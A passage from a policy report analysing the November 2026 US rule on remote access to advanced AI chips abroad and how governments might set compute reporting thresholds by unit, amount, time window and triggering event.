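None of these totals was ever used. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the text stayed in the regulations. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned that the current administration or a later one could still enforce it, and advised companies against long-term plans that assumed it would not be enforced. In August 2026, the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still included the instruction for licence applicants to calculate their TPP separately for each country with an allocation.

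The announcement also left companies unsure about older rules. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. BIS took a year to clear up whether this requirement still covered those companies' subsidiaries abroad. It confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026, described in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026. In its new rule, BIS says that the old one "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

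In between, press reports in March 2026 described a draft with tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The draft seems to have been dropped, because Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the main changes in the November rule and mentions no such tiers. The unit would also have needed a clearer definition, because "GB300" can mean a module with two GPUs or, loosely, one of those GPUs. At 54,000 TPP per GPU, 1,000 GB300s could be 54 million or 108 million TPP.

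### Access: the licence trigger of November 2026

Before the new rule, a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but appeared to be free to rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centers there began supplying Chinese customers. According to the article, some of the chips were probably also smuggled from there to China.

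BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the new rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

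The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, contains the licence requirement described in the first section of this report. It applies when an exporter knows that its chips or servers are going to a data center abroad that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

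The size of the shipment doesn't affect whether the supplier needs a licence. If a data center already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier needs a licence to send it one more server. But a supplier can send 10,000 H100s to a data center with no restricted customers without a licence under this section. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much the data center itself has bought.

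The section also does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover compute rented from them. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without setting off this trigger, although the same rental in Johor would be more than six times the threshold.

Compute for a "commercial recommender system" is exempt if the exporter files a report with BIS. The system must do nothing except rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A shopping site that used the same chips to write its product descriptions would lose the exemption, because the definition excludes any system that generates new content. The exemption depends on how customers use the chips day to day, which the exporter cannot observe directly.

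### How the 12 million is added up

A buyer would need 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s to exceed 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review. Nvidia also sells B300s in racks of 72. Each rack has a TPP of about 3.9 million, so three racks stay just below the threshold and four exceed it.

The sum covers only the chips that restricted companies can use, so the rest of the data center doesn't count. Take a data center with 10,000 H100s that rents 900 of them to one Chinese company. The relevant figure is

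900 × 15,832 ≈ 14.2 million TPP

which is over the threshold, although the company uses only 9 percent of the site.

It is less clear how the rule counts compute when there are several restricted customers. Suppose one Chinese company rents 500 of the chips and an unrelated one rents 400. Their combined total is the same 14.2 million TPP, made up of 7.9 million for the first and 6.3 million for the second. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that "companies" covered by the rule receive, which suggests a single total for all of them. A National Law Review alert describes access provided to "a company", which suggests a separate total for each. The first reading, which applies the threshold to the data center rather than to any one customer, is stricter and probably fits the rule's purpose better, because a data center that serves dozens of small Chinese customers is still providing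 a lot of compute to China.

The rule also counts capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital as well as physical. If an operator rents a Chinese company 450 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is again 14.2 million TPP.

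The 2024 proposal set the threshold for this at 300 gigabits per second, which an engineer could check but which would have become outdated as networks got faster. The new definition depends on how the sites operate, so it should last longer, but it is harder to apply. For example, a cloud provider may copy data between all its sites as a backup but never run one job across two of them. If a link requires all three features that Morrison Foerster lists, backups alone don't link the sites, but a provider that also moves customers' work to whichever site is least busy may have linked its whole network. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count the sites together, and says that how BIS adds them up is one of the main points on which the industry should comment.

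The rule apparently counts unlinked sites separately, since the definition would otherwise have no purpose. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, it has access to 15.8 million TPP in total, but each operator provides only 7.9 million. Neither operator needs a licence under this section, and each may be unaware of the other. The bank and handgun rules have the same gap.

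The length of a rental does not affect the sum either. TPP measures speed, so a company that rents 800 H100s for a week has the same aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year, although the second can perform 52 times as many operations. None of the law firms mentions a minimum rental period. Without one, a short rental above the threshold could require a licence while a much longer one just below it would not.

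BIS also applies a second threshold, which is a share instead of an amount. In its view, the 2023 licence requirement covers chips sent to a data center where one restricted company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total compute. The two thresholds catch different data centers:

| H100s in the data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Share of the compute | Aggregate TPP | Threshold exceeded |
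|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 67% | 6.3 million | Share only |
| 10,000 | 900 | 9% | 14.2 million | Amount only |
| 1,200 | 900 | 75% | 14.2 million | Both |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 4.7 million | Neither |

A reporting threshold set as a share of a data center's compute covers a small data center built mainly for one customer, which a threshold set as a fixed amount would miss. But a buyer can stay below the share more easily as the data center grows, so the fixed amount matters more for frontier-scale compute.

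### What the seller has to find out

A chip seller usually doesn't know who rents time on the chips after delivery. BIS therefore expects the exporter to get information from the data center about the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and to be able to show it to BIS. The checks must establish whether persons from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

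If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag. The exporter is then presumed to have knowledge and needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. This presumption applies even if the exporter suspects nothing, so the rule is much stricter than the bank rule, which requires at least an actual suspicion.

The presumption removes the advantage of staying ignorant, which is the usual weakness of a knowledge test. As a result, some licence applications will concern data centers that have no restricted customers but have poor records or strict confidentiality terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they now need. A list of customers and their owners isn't enough, because the threshold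 depends on how much compute each of them can use.

The exporter may also have to look beyond the immediate customer, because the rule covers access through an intermediary and cases in which an unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company. The exporter may therefore depend on what a data center knows about the work its customers do for their own customers, and this information becomes less reliable with each additional party.

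If a data center operator starts using its chips to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence like a new shipment. This applies even if somebody else imported the chips. An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that such a change will need authorisation. BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a licence for specified items if it sees an unacceptable risk.

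The total can cross the reporting threshold without anybody buying a chip. If an operator that rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies signs a contract to rent them another 100, its restricted access rises from 11.1 million TPP to 12.7 million, even if it bought no chips that month.

### Data centers that were already serving restricted companies

Some data centers were above the threshold before the rule existed. To keep providing "significant" compute to restricted companies, they must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Under the rule, they otherwise "face future export restrictions". A separate clause gave shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The rule applied to everyone else from the day of publication. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the comment period doesn't delay anyone's duties.

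The 90-day provision is one of the least clear parts of the rule. WilmerHale notes that it doesn't define "significant", although BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind, and doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. If the chips arrived before November and the operator keeps the same customers, there is no new shipment or change of use, so it's hard to see which act needs a licence. In practice, BIS's leverage is over the next delivery, so a data center that plans to expand has a strong reason to apply, while one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose by not applying.

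Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A stock trigger raises the same problem, because some actors will already be over the threshold on the first day. A purchase trigger can avoid this by counting only purchases made after the rule takes effect.

### Monthly reports on US-headquartered buyers

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the recipient will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than those sent elsewhere to be diverted to prohibited users. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

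In the first five countries, the monthly reports described in the first section replace this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Each report must also give the chips' TPP, their final destination and any additional end users. It is due by the first business day of the following month. A supplier that shipped on Monday 30 November 2026 had until Tuesday 1 December to report the shipment, whereas a bank has 15 days to report a cash deposit.

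BIS could use these reports to add up one buyer's purchases even if the buyer split an order among suppliers, because every shipment has to be reported. For example, three suppliers might send 300 H100s to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, 400 to its subsidiary in Singapore and 200 to its subsidiary in Brazil. The suppliers don't have to know about each other. BIS can sort the reports by ultimate parent and find that the company has received 900 H100s, or 14.2 million TPP.

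The reports leave out compute that the same company installs in the United States, which may be most of its total, and in Japan or Germany. They cover only buyers that BIS trusts enough to excuse from a licence. BIS gets the quantities for other buyers in the five countries from licence applications, so an official would have to combine the reports and the applications to get a full count there.

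The 12 million TPP threshold also applies to data centers run by companies headquartered in the United States. An American company in Singapore can receive chips without the country licence, but it still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it rents too much of its capacity to Chinese companies.

### Whether BIS may regulate rented compute

For most of the past two decades, BIS held that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity exports nothing because it sends the user no goods, software or technology. In Wiley's view, the new interim final rule narrows this position considerably but doesn't overturn it entirely.

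WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations, allows BIS to go this far. It notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new powers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill, which the House passed, would extend BIS's authority to remote access by foreign persons. The bill has not become law and will lapse with the outgoing Congress unless the Senate acts first.

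BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in a passage of the rule that The Vanguard USA quotes. On this view, the rule still regulates hardware. An exporter needs a licence because of the chips' destination and intended use, and export law has long attached conditions to the use of goods. The support for the bill isn't conclusive either, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

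The argument is strongest for new shipments, where chips cross a border and the exporter knows, or is presumed to know, what they are for. It is much weaker when an operator that has owned its chips for years takes on a new customer, because calling that a "transfer" requires treating a change of customer as a movement of goods. A court could accept the rule for new shipments and reject it when existing chips get a new customer. The threshold would then still apply to sellers, but data centers would be free of most of their continuing duty.

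The 2023 requirement applies to chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this always included chips sent to a data center where such a company was the main remote user, and it advises companies that broke the requirement under this reading to disclose that voluntarily. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes the effect as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Wiley directly contradicts BIS, stating that export controls did not bar data centers from giving such companies remote access before November 2026.

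BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible, but a company that read the phrase alongside the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think renting was allowed. BIS would have trouble explaining why it left those opinions uncorrected for three years. Such a company must now either report itself for something it believed was lawful or risk a penalty later.

Requiring purchases to be reported would avoid much of this dispute when chips cross a border, because selling a chip to a foreign buyer is clearly an export. The November rule provides no similar legal basis for reporting purchases within the United States. None of the rules discussed here now requires an American company to report the chips it buys and installs at home. The 2024 proposal would have required this for the largest clusters, under the Defense Production Act.

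## Choosing the unit and the amount

The November 2026 rule counts TPP, the 2024 proposal counted operations per second, and the example in the first section counted chips. A drafter could also use dollars or megawatts, which companies already track. The choice of unit comes first because it affects how quickly the amount goes out of date.

### Five possible units

| Unit | What it measures | Who already records it | How it ages or misleads |
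|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number of processors | Buyers and sellers, in their order books | Newer chips do more work each |
| TPP | Peak speed multiplied by bit length | Chip makers and exporters, for export licensing | Scores each chip at its best precision, even if the owner never uses it |
| Operations per second | Peak speed | Chip makers, on their datasheets | Changes with the precision and with sparsity |
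| Dollars | Spending | Buyers and sellers, in their accounts | Prices vary between buyers, and a dollar buys more compute each year |
| Megawatts | Electrical capacity | Utilities and permit offices | Newer chips do more work per watt, and "capacity" has several meanings |

A chip count is easy to check against an invoice, but a threshold set in chips quickly becomes outdated as chips get more powerful. The Decoder reported that by January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 percent. A B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 54,000, or 3.4 times that of an H100. If a drafter set a threshold of 3,000 chips with H100s in mind, a buyer of B300s could acquire the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s before having to report.

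TPP corrects for this, and exporters of advanced chips already have to know it. A TPP total also needs a minimum for each chip, since every laptop has some TPP. That minimum could come from the most tightly controlled class in the US export rules, which starts at 4,800 TPP and includes some chips from 1,600, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). But chip makers could design chips to fall below the minimum. Nvidia and AMD have already designed chips for Chinese customers around US export controls, including the H20.

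TPP and the H100-equivalent can also give different figures for the same chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips by their 8-bit speed without sparsity, or by their 16-bit speed if they cannot work at 8 bits. TPP uses whichever precision gives the highest result. Suppose a new chip is as fast as an H100 at 8 bits and four times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Its TPP is twice the H100's, but Epoch AI would still count it as one H100. The TPP figure is fairer if the owner can do useful work at 4 bits; otherwise Epoch AI's is. Both units also rely on rated speeds, which may overstate the performance of some chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) includes this caution with its finding that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China.

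A dollar threshold would rely on records that companies keep carefully, and it could cover rentals as well as purchases. Analysts often estimate chip holdings from financial figures because they lack better data. For instance, Epoch AI estimates the largest companies' holdings partly from Nvidia's disclosure that four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. But dollars are an imprecise measure of compute, because a large customer may pay less per chip than a small one, and one invoice may include servers and networking that another leaves out.

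A dollar also buys more compute over time. Human Progress reprints findings from a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, in which performance grew 2.5-fold each year while hardware costs and power requirements doubled annually. Compute per dollar and per megawatt therefore rose by about 25 percent a year. If that continued, after three years a buyer could get nearly twice as much compute under the same dollar threshold.

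Megawatts are attractive because outsiders can estimate them from satellite images of cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But power is only a rough guide to compute. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and Oracle's Abilene site at 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene has a fifth less power but a quarter more compute, probably because the two sites use different chips.

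A megawatt threshold would also need a definition of which power counts. If a data center can draw 100 megawatts from the grid, Epoch AI's ratios imply that its computing equipment accounts for between 67 and 83 megawatts, and the chips alone for about 50. Its average consumption is also lower than its capacity, because chips sit idle and need maintenance.

Power works better as a check on reports in another unit. If a company reports 5,000 H100s at a site that draws enough power for 50,000, an official has a reason to ask what is using the rest of the power. Malaysia may soon be able to make this comparison. Its trade minister has said that data centers will have to disclose both GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

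### The US thresholds in H100s

The table converts the thresholds in the previous section to numbers of H100s so that they can be compared. It divides each threshold by the H100's TPP or by the chip's speed at the stated precision. Of the amounts below, only the 12 million TPP is in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Calculation | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of one shipment, January 2025 | 3.2 million TPP | 3.2 million ÷ 15,832 | About 200 |
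| Compute for restricted companies, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 12 million ÷ 15,832 | About 760 |
| One recipient's yearly allowance, January 2025 | 26.9 million TPP | 26.9 million ÷ 15,832 | About 1,700 |
| One country's default allocation, January 2025 | 790 million TPP | 790 million ÷ 15,832 | About 50,000 |
| Computing cluster, September 2024, at 8 bits | 10²⁰ operations per second | 10²⁰ ÷ 1,979 trillion | About 50,500 |
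| Computing cluster, September 2024, at 16 bits | 10²⁰ operations per second | 10²⁰ ÷ 990 trillion | About 101,000 |

The last two rows use the same threshold, so a drafter who counts operations per second has to specify the precision and whether to include sparsity. Including sparsity doubles an H100's rated 8-bit speed to nearly 4,000 trillion operations per second, so only about 25,300 chips would reach 10²⁰. The 2023 order used the phrase "theoretical maximum", which could be read to include sparsity.

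The drafter could write "10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, without sparsity", or convert the threshold to TPP, whose definition settles both precision and sparsity. Converting still requires the drafter to choose a precision, because 10²⁰ operations per second is 1.6 billion TPP at 16-bit precision and 800 million at 8-bit. But the drafter makes that choice once, so companies don't have to guess which precision applies.

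### Deriving an amount from a purpose

Suppose a government wants to know who could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 order. The number of operations a cluster performs is

C = S × u × t

S is its peak speed in operations per second and t is the running time in seconds. The remaining term, u, is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose some of it waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, a cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold would need

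10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The order's two thresholds are therefore reasonably consistent, since the smallest reportable cluster could complete the smallest reportable training run in a month. This result isn't very sensitive to the assumed utilisation, as the run would still take only 39 days at 30 percent.

The 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule is equivalent to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits. The same sum gives

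10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4) ≈ 330 million seconds ≈ 10.5 years

A threshold of 12 million TPP is far too low to serve as a warning of a 10²⁶ run, because that much compute would take ten years to complete one, and nobody would train a model for that long. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated concern in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is compute that restricted companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, and running a finished model takes much less compute than training it. Twelve million TPP is about 95 servers with eight H100s each, which is probably enough to run many copies of a model at once. Those servers could also complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, in about 13 months.

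The low amount also makes sense because BIS applies it to each data center or linked group. A restricted company would need space in more than 130 unlinked data centers, each below the threshold, to have as much compute as one 10²⁰ cluster, and it couldn't use them as one cluster. The count covers only restricted companies, so BIS can set the amount low without other customers' rentals triggering a licence requirement. A reporting rule that applied the 12 million to all buyers would lose that advantage.

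To get a threshold from a purpose, the drafter can turn the formula round:

S = C ÷ (u × t)

This requires a decision about how long a training run might plausibly last. With the same assumptions as before, the amounts for a 10²⁶ run are:

| Longest run to allow for | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 97,000 | 1.5 billion |
| 90 days | About 32,500 | 510 million |
| 1 year | About 8,000 | 130 million |

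If the threshold is meant to show who could carry out a given training run, it is safer to assume that a buyer uses all its chips for that run. Large developers don't do this in practice. OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and development and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments. But assuming that a buyer puts only a quarter of its chips into its largest run would raise the 90-day threshold to 130,000 H100s. A new company with 40,000 H100s and no customers could then put every chip into one run without its purchases being reported to the regulator.

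If operations of any bit length count equally towards 10²⁶, a developer that trains at 8 bits instead of 16 can reach the total in the same time with half as many H100s.

### How many buyers each amount would capture

The choice hardly matters for the largest AI developers, which are far above all these amounts. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. But even the low end of SpaceXAI's range, 551,000, is more than five times the 2024 cluster threshold.

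OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a purchase trigger would mostly capture their cloud providers. Ownership is even more concentrated than use. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together held a little over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

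Nobody publishes a list of owners by size, but these figures limit how many large owners there could be. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If the five largest owners had 71 percent of what was sold, everyone else had about 5.8 million. Dividing that by a threshold gives the maximum number of other owners who could have reached it. For a threshold of 101,000 H100s, that is at most 57 other owners, or 62 including the five largest.

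For a minimum, one can add up the sites that Epoch AI attributes to each named owner.

| Threshold in H100s | Where it comes from | Fewest owners, end of 2025 | Most owners, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 | 2024 cluster proposal, at 16 bits | 6 | About 60 |
| 50,000 | One country's allocation, or the cluster proposal at 8 bits | 7 | About 120 |
| 32,500 | 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 8 | About 180 |
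| 8,000 | 10²⁶ operations in a year | 9 | About 730 |
| 760 | November 2026 rule | 9 | About 7,700 |

The true numbers for the top three rows are probably much nearer the minimum, because the maximum assumes that every smaller owner stopped exactly at the threshold, and SpaceXAI alone had several times that much. BIS's 2024 forecast of no more than 15 companies above its thresholds for models and clusters falls within the range. The bottom rows provide very little information, because Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts and its data can't show how many companies own 1,000 or 10,000 H100s. A government considering a threshold that low should first ask the chip sellers for sales figures.

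The table counts what companies owned. A purchase trigger would capture fewer of them, depending on how much they bought within its window.

### Why the right amount changes

The 2024 cluster threshold matched the largest data centers of its time. In September 2024, the month BIS published its proposal, the first Colossus data center, now owned by SpaceXAI, set a record of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled every seven months, and the latest holder, Colossus 2, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's data included 22 sites with at least 100,000, although a site may have several buildings that are not networked as one cluster.

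Developers' total compute has grown as fast. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and about 17 times as many two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends held. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 28 hours.

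If the purpose is to identify the leading developers, the threshold should therefore rise. Improving chips are another reason to raise it, because a fixed amount of TPP gradually becomes an ordinary purchase for a medium-sized company.

A threshold meant to identify anyone who could build a model with some dangerous ability should fall over time, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. A government that set its threshold at 100,000 H100s in September 2024 would have had to lower it to 25,000 by September 2026. Over the same two years, a threshold that kept pace with the largest data center would have risen to about 1.1 million, more than 40 times as many, so no single amount can serve both purposes for long.

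### Fixed, indexed and rank-based thresholds

A fixed amount is the simplest to follow. A buyer needs only its own records, and it can tell months ahead that it will have to report. But changing the amount takes a new rule or law, and legislators may never act, as with the $10,000 threshold for cash. In the meantime, more companies reach it. According to Epoch AI's data, at least six named owners had 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at least nine did by the end of May 2026. This growth may be tolerable for some years if companies only have to report, since officials can read a few dozen or even a few hundred reports.

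An indexed threshold changes each year by a formula. The drafter sets a starting amount T₀ and a yearly growth factor g, and after n years the threshold is

Tₙ = T₀ × gⁿ

The main difficulty is choosing g. The 500 supercomputers in the dataset above grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the record for the largest data center has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. After two years, a threshold indexed to the first rate would be about 6 times its original level, and one indexed to the second would be nearly 11 times.

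Linking the threshold to the current record would be worse, because the record moves in jumps. It rose from about 490,000 H100-equivalents to 690,000 in less than four weeks in early 2026, when Amazon expanded New Carlisle. Under such a rule, that expansion would have changed every other company's duties within a month. An average over a year or more would be steadier. The government would also need figures it could defend in court, and the public ones are estimates by a research group.

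Raising the threshold in line with growth also exempts buyers whose abilities haven't shrunk. A company that owned 100,000 H100s in 2024 would fall below the threshold by 2026, even though better training methods would let it build a more capable model. This kind of indexing therefore suits a rule meant to track who leads the field. A rule about dangerous abilities would need a threshold that falls as training methods improve, and that improvement is harder to measure than the size of a data center.

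A rank-based threshold applies to a set number of buyers, such as the five largest, so the number of reports never grows. But a buyer can't calculate its rank without knowing what its competitors bought. Outside estimates can't settle the ranking, since Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely. The regulator would have to collect everyone's totals first, which requires a fixed threshold. A rank-based threshold can also exclude very large buyers. In May 2026, a rule for the five largest owners would have left out at least four with over 100,000 H100-equivalents each, about as many as the world's largest data center had in September 2024.

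A fixed amount in TPP, reviewed yearly, seems the best choice for a reporting rule about who could train a given model. The government can rank buyers afterwards if it wants to ask the largest ones more questions. The published rule should state both the amount and the assumptions behind it, so that a reviewer can change an assumption and recalculate. For example, if the original concern was a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the threshold is about 510 million TPP. If reviewers later find that developers can get the same abilities from half as many operations, the threshold falls to about 255 million.

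## Choosing the period and what counts as an acquisition

A threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents could mean 5,000 in one order, in one calendar year, in any twelve months, or held at one time. The drafter also has to decide on which date a chip joins the total, whether a rented chip counts, and when a chip that the buyer sells or scraps drops out. (The figure of 5,000 is only illustrative.)

### Four ways to count over time

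A per-transaction rule compares each order with the threshold by itself. Under a calendar count, the buyer adds up its deliveries from 1 January and goes back to zero a year later, as recipients would have done for the yearly allowance in the January 2025 rule. A rolling window has no fixed start. On the date of each delivery, t, the buyer calculates

R(t) = all deliveries in the twelve months ending on t

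For a stock trigger, it calculates

S(t) = everything acquired up to t − everything disposed of up to t

Suppose two buyers start receiving H100-equivalents in July. Buyer A receives 600 a month for one year and Buyer B receives 300 a month for two years, so each ends up with 7,200.

| Way of counting | Buyer A | Buyer B | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No report | No report | The order itself |
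| Calendar year | No report; 3,600 in each year | No report; at most 3,600 in a year | One running total, reset each January |
| Rolling twelve months | Report at the ninth delivery, in March | No report; never above 3,600 | A dated list of the last twelve months' deliveries |
| Stock trigger | Report at the ninth delivery, in March | Report at the seventeenth delivery, in November of the second year | An inventory of everything held, with evidence of disposals |

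Buyer A avoids a report under the calendar count only because New Year falls in the middle of its deliveries. If it had started in January, its total would have passed 5,000 in September. The rolling window gives the same result whatever month the buyer starts.

A rolling twelve-month count never reaches 5,000 for a steady buyer that receives fewer than 417 a month. Buyer B could receive 300 a month for ten years and hold 36,000 H100-equivalents without filing a report. With a 24-month window, Buyer B would have to report at its seventeenth delivery, as it would under the stock trigger. A longer window makes the rolling count work more like the stock trigger, but the buyer has to keep its delivery records for longer.

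A seller can apply the first three methods to its own sales, but not a stock trigger, because it doesn't know what the buyer has since resold or scrapped. The buyer may also have trouble counting chips that are several years old, so a new rule should allow a few months for the first inventory.

US merger law uses both a trigger based on total holdings and a rolling window. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) explains that a share purchase is reportable if it would leave the buyer holding more than $50 million of a company's voting shares, including those it already owned. The threshold now changes every year. For assets, such as factories, FTC guidance instead applies a rolling 180-day window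 to earlier purchases.

The stock trigger is the better choice for a rule about who could train a given model, whenever the buyer does the reporting. The previous section based its thresholds on the total speed of the chips a developer can use in one run, and that speed doesn't depend on when the developer bought them. A twelve-month count shows how fast a buyer is growing, which an official may also want to know.

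### The event that starts the clock

A company may order, pay for, receive, install and first use a chip on five different dates, and the first and last can be far apart. NVIDIA (2025) announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would initially adopt one gigawatt of capacity on its Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. The first quarter of Vera Rubin production shipments began more than eight months later, in late July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the largest cloud companies then took about a month to bring the systems into production, half the time Grace Blackwell took.

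| Event | Warning before first use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding order | About nine months or more for Vera Rubin | Buyers cancel, postpone or change orders |
| Payment | Depends on the contract | A deposit doesn't correspond to a number of chips |
| Delivery | One to two months | Little time to act |
| Installation | Less than delivery gives | Only the buyer knows the date |
| First use | None | Chips in storage don't count |

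The nine-month figure is based on one product that was not yet shipping when the companies made their agreement, so a buyer of chips already in production may have a much shorter wait. The announcement also doesn't show when the chips were ordered. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so a cloud provider may have ordered them on a different date.

Nvidia commits to its own purchases further in advance. Tom's Hardware reports that by late October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, and expected to take only $69 billion of that by the end of January. These contracts are with its suppliers and don't show how long its customers wait. Nvidia also commits in advance to cloud services and data center leases, and these commitments rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in one quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*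 (2026).

Multi-year contracts make the choice of date matter much more. Suppose Buyer A signed one contract for all 7,200 H100-equivalents in the November before its first delivery. A rule based on orders would require a report that November, while a rule based on deliveries would not require one until the ninth delivery arrives in March, 16 months later.

The drafter then has to decide how firm an order must be to count. Under the merger rules, the 180-day calculation can include assets for which the buyer has only signed a letter of intent, according to Mondaq's *Amendments to HSR Premerger Notification Rules Take Effect*. For compute, this would produce some misleading totals. In the same November 2025 release, NVIDIA described a "strategic partnership" to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. At the ratios of the two large sites in the previous section, that is 8 to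 12 million H100-equivalents, or about half of everything chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. If a plan on that scale counted from the day of the announcement, the regulator would record the buyer as owning all that compute years before the data centers existed.

A rule based on first use has the opposite problem, because it would leave out compute that has been sold but is not running. Epoch AI estimates that this was about a fifth of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

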